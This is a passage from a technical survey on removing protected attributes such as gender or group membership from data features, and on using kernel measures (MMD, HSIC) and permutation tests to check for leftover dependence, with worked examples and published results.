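| 1 | No | (1, 0) | (1.1, −0.1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | Yes | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) |

The four cleaned vectors are all different, so Z reveals everybody's group. Every cleaned vector is √0.02, or about 0.14, from the nearest feature vector. The function "has a degree" is in the feature space with norm 1, so the approximation error is zero and the bound is 0.14. The true value is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. (The shorter argument gives 0.07.)

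The bound is informative here, but the last column shows that moving to the nearest feature vector has undone the cleaning, so W is the original X. The bound is small because having a degree was only weakly related to the group before cleaning.

When the inputs form a continuous range, the projection does not simply return X. For the six applicants, the nearest inputs are about 3.4, 4.6 and 6.9 years in group 0, and −0.1, 4.9 and 8.3 years in group 1. The group averages were originally 3 and 5 and are now 5.0 and 4.4, so the gap has shrunk from 2 years to about 0.6, and group 0 now has the higher average. The propositions do not cover this case, because the quadratic kernel is not strictly positive definite. The bound would be useless even if they did. The cleaned vector for the group 1 applicant with no experience is about 12 units from the curve, and d is about 5.1, so f would need a norm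 below 0.05 to keep ‖f‖ d below 0.25.

The second part of Proposition 2 extends the bound to Z. Suppose an event defined by Z differs from some event defined by W with probability at most c. The bound for Z is then the bound for W plus 2c, which is useful only if c is below ⅛. In the degree example, Z identifies group 1 exactly, but the closest event defined by W is "has a degree", which is wrong for 40% of people, so 2c is 0.8. An organisation that wants the benefit of the projection therefore has to pass along only W and discard Z.

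Proposition 3 concerns estimating d from a sample, by averaging the distances for n people. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε² / (25M²)),

where M is the length of the longest feature vector. For the Gaussian kernel M is 1, and being 95% sure of an error below 0.05 takes about 18,400 people. There is a catch, however. The estimator averages the distances, whereas Proposition 2 uses their root mean square, which is never smaller. For the six applicants the average distance is 2.8, little more than half of 5.1. Averaging the squared distances and taking the root would fix this, though the error formula would change.

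Grünewälder and Khaleghi leave open whether closeness to the curve can be used to achieve complete independence. The degree example suggests that the projection alone will not achieve it.

### Normality in the feature space

Cleaning in the feature space would be enough if φ(X) and S were jointly normal, for the same reason that the linear kernel is enough when X and S are jointly normal. For an attribute with a few values, cleaning would be enough if φ(X) were normal within each group and had the same variances and covariances in every group.

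By the all-or-nothing result, the whole vector can't meet the condition under the quadratic or Gaussian kernel, except in trivial cases. What may be roughly normal is a short summary of it, and that is what Sadeghi and colleagues assume. Their method turns X into a small number r of new features, each a direction of a kernel's feature space, and penalises

Dep(Z, S) = the sum of Cov(Zⱼ, β(S))² over the r features and over a basis of functions β of S.

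This is HSIC with a linear kernel for Z. Sadeghi and colleagues chose it because the full HSIC would put a second kernel on top of the first, and the problem would no longer have an exact solution. They argue that little is lost if Z and β(S) are approximately jointly normal, and say that otherwise the measure captures only mean-independence.

Their argument for normality uses a 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately normal. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the n numbers k(x₁, X), ..., k(xₙ, X), one per person in the training data. With n in the thousands and r small, Z is a low-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional vector.

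That vector can have far fewer effective dimensions than its length suggests, though. Under the quadratic kernel with one input feature, each of the n numbers is (1 + xᵢX)², so every weighted sum of them is a parabola in X, however large n is. Sadeghi and colleagues use richer kernels such as the Gaussian, which reduce the dimension less severely, but all n numbers are still functions of the same few inputs. The assumption seems more plausible for their face images, with 256 numbers per image, than for their census data, with 16 features per person. The 1984 result also applies only to most projections, and their method selects projections for a purpose, so the ones it selects may be exceptions. They report that Dep fell almost in step with a stricter measure of dependence in their experiments, which supports using it on those datasets but doesn't guarantee the same result on others.

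### Quadratic erasure that adds information

The same kind of leak has turned up in image classification. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, studied whether neural networks can still learn to classify images after the simplest differences between the classes are removed. The attribute they erased was the class itself, such as "ship". LEACE gives all classes the same average image. Their new method, quadratic LEACE (QLEACE), also gives them the same variances and covariances. They prove that when the averages, variances and covariances all match, no quadratic function of the pixels predicts the class better than a constant does, under any convex loss.

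QLEACE avoids the cleaning formula's impossible vectors because it edits X rather than φ(X), so the squared feature is always the square of the edited feature. It uses optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least change, to choose a linear map (plus a constant) for each group. These maps give all groups the same averages and covariances with the smallest mean squared change. With a single feature, the map stretches or shrinks each group around its average until all groups have the same standard deviation, which is the average of the original ones weighted by group size. For two equally large groups with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the target is 1.5, so the map multiplies deviations by 1.5 in the first group and by 0.75 in the second. If both groups are normally distributed, the edited feature is independent of the group.

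Real data are seldom normal, and the maps themselves can leave a trace of the attribute. If the feature is a test score in whole points, adjacent edited scores are 1.5 points apart in one group and 0.75 in the other. Quirke and Belrose describe a similar effect in images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the possible images form a box with one dimension per pixel value. A separate map for each class slants this box differently, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the slanted boxes.

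*Description length* measures how hard the edited images were to learn from. It is the area under the curve of a network's loss as the training set grows, so a lower number means easier learning. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel values rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. ALF-QLEACE is an approximate version of QLEACE that applies the same map to every image.

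| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | ALF-QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet (an early convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 (a transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

QLEACE made learning much harder than LEACE did for the two simpler networks, but it made learning far easier for ConvNeXt V2 than it was on the unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. The two modern networks at first learned more slowly from QLEACE images than from any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss fell sharply and ended up lower than on unedited images. Swin V2 still has a high description length because it started slowly. Simple networks can sometimes use the added information too, since QLEACE also backfired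 for feedforward networks with two or three layers on another image dataset, CIFARNet.

An auditor who tested the edited CIFAR-10 images with only a plain network, or stopped training a modern one after ten passes, would have concluded that the erasure worked very well.

Neither ALF-QLEACE nor ordinary LEACE, including LEACE applied to φ(X), can add information about the class, because neither uses the class of the image it is editing. But ALF-QLEACE leaves some of the quadratic information in place. It also made learning slightly easier for ConvNeXt V2 than no editing did, perhaps because it removes the directions in which the classes' variances differ most. A small drop in description length is therefore weak evidence of added information, but a drop from 5.09 to 1.67 is hard to explain without it.

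## Which kernels detect which kinds of dependence?

An auditor who checks cleaned features for remaining dependence has to decide which functions of them to check. One way to search for such functions is to train a network, but on the CIFAR-10 images the answer varied greatly from one network to the next. A kernel fixes the set of functions in advance, and a single formula covers all of them. The auditor applies the kernel k after the cleaning, to measure the remaining dependence. It compares two people's values of Z, where Z can be one cleaned number, several numbers, or a vector from another kernel's feature space.

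### Distances between average feature vectors

For a two-valued attribute, let μ₁ be the average of φ(Z) in group 1 and μ₀ its average in group 0. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between these two vectors, ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖. Multiplying out its square gives

MMD² = E[k(U, U′)] + E[k(V, V′)] − 2E[k(U, V)],

where U and U′ are the cleaned features of two random members of group 1, and V and V′ are those of two random members of group 0. MMD is zero when people are, on average, as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own.

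The six job applicants had cleaned experience of 1, 4 and 7 years in group 0 and −1, 5 and 8 years in group 1. Both groups average 4, so MMD is zero under the linear kernel. Under the quadratic kernel (1 + xy)², the average similarity is 933 within group 1, 517 within group 0 and 693 between the groups, which gives MMD² = 933 + 517 − 1,386 = 64. The groups' average feature vectors differ only in the entry for x², which is 30 in group 1 and 22 in group 0, so MMD² is also (30 − 22)² = 64.

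*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) gives a second description of MMD, which explains its name. MMD is the largest difference between the groups' averages of h(Z) that any direction h of length 1 can produce. The difference for a given h is ⟨h, μ₁ − μ₀⟩, which is largest when h points the same way as μ₁ − μ₀. Up to its length, this best direction is the *witness function*

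w(x) = E[k(x, U)] − E[k(x, V)].

For the applicants, the witness function is 8x², so x² is the quadratic function that separates the groups most clearly. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) uses the witness function to rank records by how much each contributes to the difference between two datasets.

The Gaussian kernel used earlier had a bandwidth of 1. With bandwidth σ it is exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)), and a larger σ makes more distant values count as similar. For the earlier groups with equal averages and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the witness function at bandwidth 1 is lowest at Z = 0 (−0.26), changes sign at Z = ±1.75 and peaks at 0.11 near Z = ±3. The best rule for guessing a person's group was to guess group 1 when |Z| exceeds 1.36. The witness function also separates values near zero from values farther away, but the kernel's smoothing moves the boundary outwards to 1.75.

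A probe that answers yes or no can also serve as a witness function. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to testing the difference in its average answer between the two groups. If the groups are equally large, this difference is twice the accuracy minus one, so 66% accuracy gives a difference of 0.32. The paper also notes that continuous scores make the test more sensitive than yes-or-no answers do.

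### From two groups to any attribute

The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) also works for attributes with many values, such as age. It needs a second kernel, ℓ, to compare two people's attributes. To compute HSIC, we choose a full set of perpendicular directions of length 1 in each of the two feature spaces, compute the covariance of f(Z) and g(S) for every pair of directions f and g, and add up the squares. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) defines HSIC equivalently as the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of Z and S and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

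For a sample of n people, Akbari and colleagues use the standard estimate

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n².

K is the n-by-n table of feature similarities k(Zᵢ, Zⱼ), and L is the table of attribute similarities ℓ(Sᵢ, Sⱼ). H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a table by H on both sides makes every row and column average zero. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals centred feature similarity times centred attribute similarity, summed over all pairs of people, so the estimate is large when people with similar attributes also have similar cleaned features. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), however many features there are (Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur, 2009, *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*).

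When S has two values, HSIC is a multiple of squared MMD. Let S be 0 or 1, let p be the share of people in group 1, and let ℓ(s, s′) = ss′. The covariance of h(Z) with S is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' averages of h(Z). Adding up the squares over all directions gives

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² MMD².

If ℓ is instead 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is twice as large. (The proof in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) uses this kernel but omits the factor of 2.) For the six applicants, HSIC is 4 with the first kernel and 8 with the second. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) shows that with more than two equally common categories, HSIC is proportional to the average squared MMD over all pairs of categories.

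The factor p²(1 − p)² shrinks HSIC when one group is a minority. It is 0.0625 when the groups are equally large and about 0.0023 when one group makes up 5% of the population, so the same difference between groups produces an HSIC about 28 times smaller. An auditor who compares HSIC values across attributes could mistake a small group for a well-protected one. MMD avoids this problem because it does not include the factor.

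### Polynomial kernels compare moments

The j-th *moment* of a variable is the average of its j-th power. For one feature and the kernel (1 + xy)ᵈ, the feature vector lists the powers of x up to the d-th, each multiplied by a constant, so squared MMD is a weighted sum of squared differences between moments:

MMD² = Σ C(d, j) (E[Uʲ] − E[Vʲ])², for j from 1 to d,

where C(d, j) is the binomial coefficient. It is zero exactly when the groups' first d moments match.

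Suppose Z is standard normal in group 0, and in group 1 it takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The odd moments are zero in both groups because both distributions are symmetric. In group 1, a third of people have Z² = 3, so the second moment is 3/3 = 1, the fourth is 9/3 = 3 and the sixth is 27/3 = 9. The standard normal has the same second and fourth moments, but its sixth is 15.

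MMD is therefore zero for every polynomial kernel of degree five or less, although Z reveals everyone's group. Anyone whose value is exactly −√3, 0 or √3 belongs to group 1, because a normal variable has zero probability of taking any of these values. The kernel (1 + xy)⁶ detects the difference in sixth moments, with a squared MMD of (15 − 9)² = 36. But a distribution on four suitably chosen values can match the normal distribution's first seven moments, and one on five values can match the first nine. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) makes the general objection that a polynomial kernel of any fixed degree cannot distinguish distributions that first differ at a higher moment.

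A polynomial kernel without the added 1 can miss much simpler differences. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (2026) notes that the feature vector of (c + xy)ᵈ keeps only the terms of degree d when c = 0. The kernel (xy)² therefore compares only second moments, so the squared MMD would be zero even if everyone in group 1 had Z = 1 and everyone in group 0 had Z = −1.

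With several features, the quadratic kernel's feature vector also includes their products. In the earlier example where S was the sign of Z₁Z₂, no kernel applied to Z₁ or Z₂ alone could detect dependence on S, because each is independent of S. The quadratic kernel applied to both features gives a squared MMD of about 3.2, all of it from the product Z₁Z₂.

The Gaussian kernel also distinguishes the three-valued distribution from the normal, with a squared MMD of about 0.011 at bandwidth 1. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) expands the Gaussian kernel's squared MMD into a weighted sum over moments of every order, in which each power of x is multiplied by exp(−x²/(2σ²)), which damps large values. Three quarters of the 0.011 comes from the damped square, x² exp(−x²/2), which averages 0.35 for the normal distribution and 0.22 for the three-valued one, even though the ordinary squares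 have equal averages.

### Characteristic and universal kernels

A kernel is *characteristic* if any two different distributions have different average feature vectors, or equivalently if MMD is zero only for identical distributions. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) gives the Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|/γ) as examples. Both are characteristic at every bandwidth. No polynomial kernel is characteristic on the real line.

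A kernel is *universal* on a closed, bounded range if its feature space contains an arbitrarily close approximation to every continuous function there. Every universal kernel is also characteristic on that range. If two distributions give every function in the feature space the same average, they also give every continuous function the same average, so they are identical. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010) note in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* that a characteristic kernel need not be universal. For example, the kernel ss′ for an attribute coded 0 or 1 is characteristic, because the average of S determines its distribution, but it isn't universal, because every function in its feature space is zero at s = 0.

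The central theorem is that if k and ℓ are both characteristic, HSIC is zero only when Z and S are independent. For a two-valued S this is immediate, since zero HSIC means zero MMD, so Z has the same distribution in both groups. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) gives a short proof for attributes of any kind, assuming kernels that depend only on the difference between their inputs. Diz-Castro and colleagues later removed that restriction.

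Gretton's proof uses the two kernels one after the other. Zero HSIC means f(Z) and g(S) have zero covariance for every pair of functions f and g in the two kernels' function spaces.

1. Fix f, and add a constant to make it positive. (This is possible when k is bounded.) Now give each person the weight f(Z). Because all the covariances are zero, weighting does not change the average of any g(S). Since ℓ is characteristic, weighting does not change the distribution of S at all. So f(Z) has zero covariance with every yes-or-no function of S, such as "over 50".
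2. Fix such a yes-or-no function. People over 50 and people under 50 have the same average of f(Z) for every f, and therefore the same average feature vector. Since k is characteristic, Z has the same distribution among both. The same argument works for any other way of dividing people by S, so Z and S are independent.

HSIC can detect every kind of dependence only if both kernels are characteristic. In Gretton's counterexample, a point is drawn uniformly from a circle centred on the origin, with a characteristic kernel for one coordinate and a linear kernel for the other. Each coordinate determines the other up to sign, but HSIC is zero because the mean of each coordinate is zero at every value of the other.

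### Bandwidth

Two characteristic kernels can give very different values for the same pair of distributions. For two normal variables with mean zero and variances a and b, the average of the Gaussian kernel is

σ / √(σ² + a + b),

a special case of a formula in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* (2024). The next table applies it to the groups with standard deviations of 1 and 2, that is, variances of 1 and 4. The third column gives the standard deviation of the estimate (in its unbiased version) if one drew 100 people for each group from the whole population, regardless of their actual group.

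| Bandwidth | Squared MMD | Chance variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.008 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.9 |

The ratio matters more than squared MMD itself because chance variation also depends on the bandwidth. With 100 people per group, the difference in spread is clear at bandwidth 1 but indistinguishable from chance variation at bandwidth 10.

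At bandwidth 10, nearly all pairs of people count as similar, and the kernel behaves almost like a linear one. A squared difference of 1 between the groups' averages of Z would add about 1/σ² = 0.01 to squared MMD, but the same squared difference between their averages of Z² would add only about 0.75/σ⁴ = 0.000075. At bandwidth 0.1, only people with nearly identical values count as similar, so most pairs contribute almost nothing.

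In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) explain the effect of bandwidth through frequencies. For any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, squared MMD adds up the squared differences between the groups' averages of cos(ωZ) and sin(ωZ) over all frequencies ω, weighted by the kernel's Fourier transform. Such a kernel is characteristic exactly when no range of frequencies has zero weight. The Gaussian kernel's weights are proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero but becomes tiny once ω is several times larger than 1/σ.

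As a result, distributions can differ substantially and still have a tiny MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove this for a broad class of characteristic kernels by moving the difference to high frequencies, which can make MMD as small as one likes. For example, let group 0 be standard normal with density p(z), and let group 1 have density p(z)(1 + sin 5z), a bell curve with ripples. Guessing group 1 whenever sin 5Z is positive is right about 66% of the time. This is almost the same accuracy as the best guess for the two groups with different spreads, but squared MMD is more than a thousand times smaller than it is for those groups.

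| Group 1 (group 0 is standard normal) | Best guess of group | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 66% | 0 | 9 | 0.094 |
| Three values | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Bell curve with ripples | 66% | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.00007 |

The last three columns are squared MMDs. Even within the Gaussian column, a larger value does not necessarily mean that a person's group is easier to guess.

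Cleaning itself can create fine patterns like these. In the clinic that recorded heights in whole centimetres, every man's cleaned height ended in .05 and every woman's in .95. The median distance between two people's cleaned heights, a common choice of bandwidth, is about 7 cm. The pattern repeats every centimetre, and a Gaussian kernel with this bandwidth gives that frequency a weight of about e^(−967) relative to the lowest frequencies. If men's and women's cleaned heights otherwise had the same distribution, this kernel would not detect the difference in any realistic sample, but one with a bandwidth of 0.05 cm would detect it easily.

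Changing the units of a feature has the same effect as changing the bandwidth, so HSIC values for differently scaled features are not comparable. *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2023) therefore uses a normalised version that divides out the variation in each direction. Simai and colleagues rely only on whether HSIC is zero, because the size of a nonzero value depends on the kernel and bandwidth.

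### Measuring dependence is not the same as cleaning

If HSIC between Z and S is exactly zero under characteristic kernels, then Z and S are independent. This theorem does not guarantee that cleaning in the feature space of a characteristic kernel makes Z independent of S.

The theorem applies the kernel to Z and requires the average of φ(Z) to be the same in every group. Cleaning in the feature space instead subtracts the conditional mean from φ(X) and outputs the result as Z. This equalises the average of Z across groups, but not necessarily the average of a further transformation of Z. Cleaning therefore guarantees zero HSIC only for a linear kernel on Z, which amounts to mean-independence. The two guarantees would coincide if each cleaned vector were still equal to φ(x) for some input x, but this is generally not the case.

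The two groups with different spreads have a squared MMD of 0.094 under the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. After cleaning in that kernel's feature space, an auditor could recompute squared MMD from the average similarities within and between the groups in the cleaned kernel matrix. With exact averages, the result would be zero, but only because the cleaning formula forces it to be. The cleaned vectors still identify nearly everyone's group because they lie on two shifted curves. To detect this, the auditor has to apply a second, nonlinear kernel to the vectors, such as a Gaussian kernel of the distances between them.

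For this reason, Akbari and colleagues aim for an output that hides the attribute even if somebody applies another feature map to it afterwards.

### Permutation tests

HSIC estimated from a sample is almost never exactly zero, even when Z and S are independent. To see how large it gets by chance, auditors use a *permutation test*. They compute HSIC on the real data, then shuffle the attribute at random among the people, which breaks any link between Z and S, and compute HSIC again. They repeat the shuffle a few hundred times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the result is significant at the 5% level. When Z and S are independent, the real arrangement is statistically no different from another shuffle, so false alarms occur about 5% of the time. Each shuffle takes little computation because it only reorders the table L and leaves K unchanged.

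Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur tested this procedure on simulated data. They rotated two independent variables with equal variance by up to 45 degrees, which creates dependence but keeps the correlation at zero. They used 200 shuffles, set the bandwidth to the median distance, and repeated each setting 500 times, with samples of 128 to 2,048. The test found the dependence more often at larger angles, in larger samples and with fewer dimensions.

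Gretton's theorem implies that, with characteristic kernels on both sides, the test will eventually detect any dependence as the sample grows, but it doesn't guarantee detection at any given sample size. In the example with only six applicants, there are 20 ways to choose which three make up group 0, and 16 of these give a squared MMD of at least 64 under the quadratic kernel, so the real arrangement looks unremarkable. No arrangement could have given a significant result. Swapping the two groups leaves MMD unchanged, so even the most extreme arrangement ties with its swapped version, and the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%.

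The example is also flawed because it tests the same six people whose records supplied the averages for the cleaning. The cleaning makes the group means equal in the real arrangement, but most shuffled arrangements have unequal means, so the real value looks too small. An auditor should test people whose records were not used to estimate the averages.

A non-significant result rules out only dependence that the test would probably have detected. In a more realistic example, where men's and women's cleaned heights are normal and men's are 9% more spread out, squared MMD would be about 0.0015 with a bandwidth of one standard deviation. With 100 people of each sex, chance alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.008, five times as large. A non-significant result would then be good evidence against a twofold difference in spread, but almost no evidence against a 9% difference.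 About 1,100 people of each sex would be needed for the squared MMD from a 9% difference to reach even twice the standard deviation due to chance.

A richer kernel can be worse at detecting dependence. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) compared kernels on simulated data in which two distributions differed only in their means. Gaussian kernels with small bandwidths were worse at finding the difference than the linear kernel, which compares only means. Cleaning has already equalised the means, so the linear kernel is of little use for auditing cleaned features. By the same logic, it is sensible to use a quadratic kernel to detect differences in spread, and Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths to detect other differences.

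Trying many kernels and reporting only the largest result would produce too many false alarms. The usual remedy is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) learn the witness function itself on the first part, then compare its averages between the groups on the second. In their experiments, this test was at least as sensitive as MMD tests.

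Tests of this kind are weakest when the dependence is confined to a few people. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* notes that if only a share ε of a dataset is unusual, squared MMD shrinks in proportion to ε². Suppose cleaning works perfectly except for 1% of one group, whose cleaned features reveal their group with certainty. Squared MMD under a Gaussian kernel is at most 2, so here it is at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. In the height example, the chance variation with 1,000 people per group is about 0.0008. The test would very probably miss this dependence, even though the features of about ten people in the sample reveal their group with certainty.

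## Do removal methods withstand nonlinear recovery, and at what cost?

A kernel test summarizes the remaining dependence in one number. A more direct check is to remove an attribute from real features and then train a range of classifiers to recover it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) did this for gender in word vectors. The researchers hypothesized that, for some kernel, removing gender once from the kernel's feature space would prevent every classifier from recovering it.

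### Deleting one direction in a kernel's feature space

The features were GloVe vectors, each a list of 300 numbers that represents a word based on the words it tends to appear with. Most words have no gender label, so Ravfogel and colleagues ranked the vocabulary along the direction from "she" to "he", took the 7,500 words at each end, and labeled each word by its end. Before any removal, they could predict these labels with over 99% accuracy using any of the kernels they tried, including the linear one.

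Their method is a game between two optimisations. One adjusts a linear classifier in the kernel's feature space to lower its logistic loss. The other raises that loss by choosing a direction w and deleting it from every feature vector, which leaves

φ(x) − (⟨w, φ(x)⟩ / ‖w‖²) w.

(To make the problem easier to solve, they also allow weighted averages of such projections.)

This game can be played using only kernel values, but evaluating the objective takes time proportional to N⁴, where N is the number of training words. For their 7,350 words, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. They therefore use the Nyström approximation, which computes the kernel matrix for only a limited number of words, here 1,024. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of that matrix then give every word a list of 1,024 numbers whose inner products approximate the kernel, so the game becomes an ordinary linear one on these lists.

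The projected features must be turned back into a word vector, but a projected feature vector is usually not the feature vector of any input, for the same reason that Grünewälder and Khaleghi's cleaned vectors lie off the curve. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a neural network to turn each original word vector into a new one whose features are close to the projected ones and have only a small component in the deleted direction. All the recovery attempts below use these new vectors.

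| Kernel used for removal | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |

The second column gives the accuracy of recovering gender with the same kernel that removed it, where chance is about 50%. From the third column on, the recovering kernel has its own fixed settings, so "polynomial against polynomial" means two polynomial kernels with different constants. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units.

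The hypothesis failed. A small network recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel was used for removal. Polynomial and Gaussian kernels were no better than linear removal at preventing nonlinear classifiers from recovering it.

Even the second column overstates how well the method protects the attribute. The 59% for polynomial kernels is an average over 18 settings, which range from 49% to 93%. For the Gaussian kernel, accuracy was 49% at the widest bandwidth, 68% at the middle one and 89% at the narrowest. The word vectors have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and the widest bandwidth was about 2.2. At that width the Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one, so its 49% mostly shows protection against a nearly linear classifier.

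Some of the 49% results may not show protection. A classifier with a hyperbolic tangent kernel scored 49% after every kind of removal, even where a linear classifier scored 65%. A classifier that put every word in the same class would also score about 49%.

### Why the protection did not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that changing a kernel, or only its settings, changes the feature map. This cannot be the whole explanation for polynomial kernels, because the feature spaces of all the degree-three kernels in the experiment contain the same functions, every polynomial of degree up to three. The settings change only how heavily each term counts. If removal had made the average of every such function equal across groups under one setting, the averages would be equal under all the others.

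The Nyström approximation is one reason they were not equal. With 300 input features, there are about 4.6 million separate terms of degree up to three. A list of 1,024 numbers can represent only a small part of that space, mainly the terms that the kernel weights most heavily. In the removing kernel, (1 + 0.05t)³, where t is the inner product of two word vectors, the weight on t² is a twentieth of the weight on t. The recovering kernel, (0.3 + 0.5t)³, gives t² more weight than t, so it relied on the terms that the removal had largely missed.

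Mapping the cleaned features back to word vectors can also make gender recoverable again. In the approximate feature space, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly only 50.59% of the time, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common class. After the mapping, classifiers with the same kernel and settings reached up to 93% accuracy. The mapping network's average error was only 1.8%, but a small, consistent error can be enough to tell two groups apart.

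For a two-valued attribute, deleting one direction is enough to make the groups' average feature vectors equal, because the averages differ only along that direction. However, other directions can be combined to rebuild the deleted one.

Take the two groups with equal averages and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the quadratic kernel. Their average feature vectors differ only in x², so the game deletes x² and keeps x. A perfect version of the mapping back would then choose the new feature W that minimises

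2(W − X)² + 2W⁴,

and its solution satisfies X = W + 2W³. An X of 3 becomes a W of 1, for example. The mapping has pulled in the large values, but anyone can calculate X from W, so the best guess of a person's group is still right 66% of the time. At least deletion, unlike the cleaning formula, cannot make S easier to recover.

Spectral attribute removal (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) has the same weakness. It replaces the game with a singular value decomposition, which it uses to find and delete the feature directions that have the most covariance with the attribute. The kernel version does this in a kernel's feature space. With a two-valued attribute, all the covariance lies along the difference between the group averages, so in the example above the method deletes x² and keeps x.

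Neither approach has to damage the features much. Kernelized erasure lowered the correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied the Gaussian version to short biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. However, the word-vector results suggest that much of the gender information remained after erasure.

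### Minimising the dependence of the output

Akbari and colleagues instead apply the kernel to the output. Their method, Obliviator, trains a neural network (the encoder) to turn X into a Z that has low HSIC with S. With characteristic kernels, zero HSIC would mean that no later classifier could recover S from Z.

A constant Z would also have zero HSIC, so the objective rewards Z for depending on other things. In each round i, the encoder minimises

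HSIC(Z, S) − a HSIC(Z, X) − b HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − c HSIC(Z, Y),

where X is the original feature vector, Xᵢ is the current round's input and Y is the outcome that somebody wants to predict, such as profession. The weights a, b and c set the balance. Without outcome labels, the method drops the last term.

Each round has a second step, which looks for functions of Z that covary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but not with any function of S in the attribute's feature space. The values of those functions become the next round's input, which makes the information worth keeping easier for the next encoder to find. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without repeated rounds or this second step, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance.

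To keep the computation manageable, Obliviator approximates the Gaussian kernel with 1,500 to 6,000 *random Fourier features*. These are functions of the form cos(ω·z + b), with random frequencies ω and shifts b, and inner products of their values approximate the kernel. As with the Nyström approximation, matching averages over a finite list of functions does not guarantee independence, so one still has to test the result.

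The main tests use Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies covering 28 professions and two genders, and two sets of tweets with race labels based on dialect. A language model such as BERT first turns each text into a list of numbers. After the best earlier removal methods were applied, probes still predicted the attribute with accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance when BERT was used without fine-tuning, and 12 to 14 points above when it was fine-tuned for the prediction task. The comparison included kernel spectral removal. Obliviator brought probe accuracy close to chance on all three datasets.

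The last part of the removal was the slowest. For the untuned BERT vectors without profession labels, lowering gender recovery from 99% to 60% took about 157 seconds, and lowering it from there to chance took another 324 seconds.

A protected attribute can still be recoverable when a probe performs at chance. In experiments by Akbari and colleagues, after a single, deeper encoder had processed the biographies, neural-network probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel still recovered gender about 80% of the time. Once they reduced the number of features, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been present in a form that was hard for the networks to learn from.

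Akbari and colleagues report the best result from ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines. They also trained a network with five hidden layers, and its accuracy on its own training data also fell to near chance. This is stronger evidence than a low test score, because a flexible network can usually memorise its training data if the groups are at all separable. But they acknowledge that there is no proof that Obliviator's training reaches zero HSIC.

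### Reconstructing X from Z and S

Simai and colleagues keep the HSIC penalty on Z and S but replace the rewards with a reconstruction task. Their conditional autoencoder, from October 2026, has an encoder that turns X into a Z of 512 numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild X from Z and S. Training minimises

the mean squared reconstruction error + λ HSIC(Z, S).

Because the decoder receives S separately, Z does not need to contain it. Everything else that the decoder needs must come from Z.

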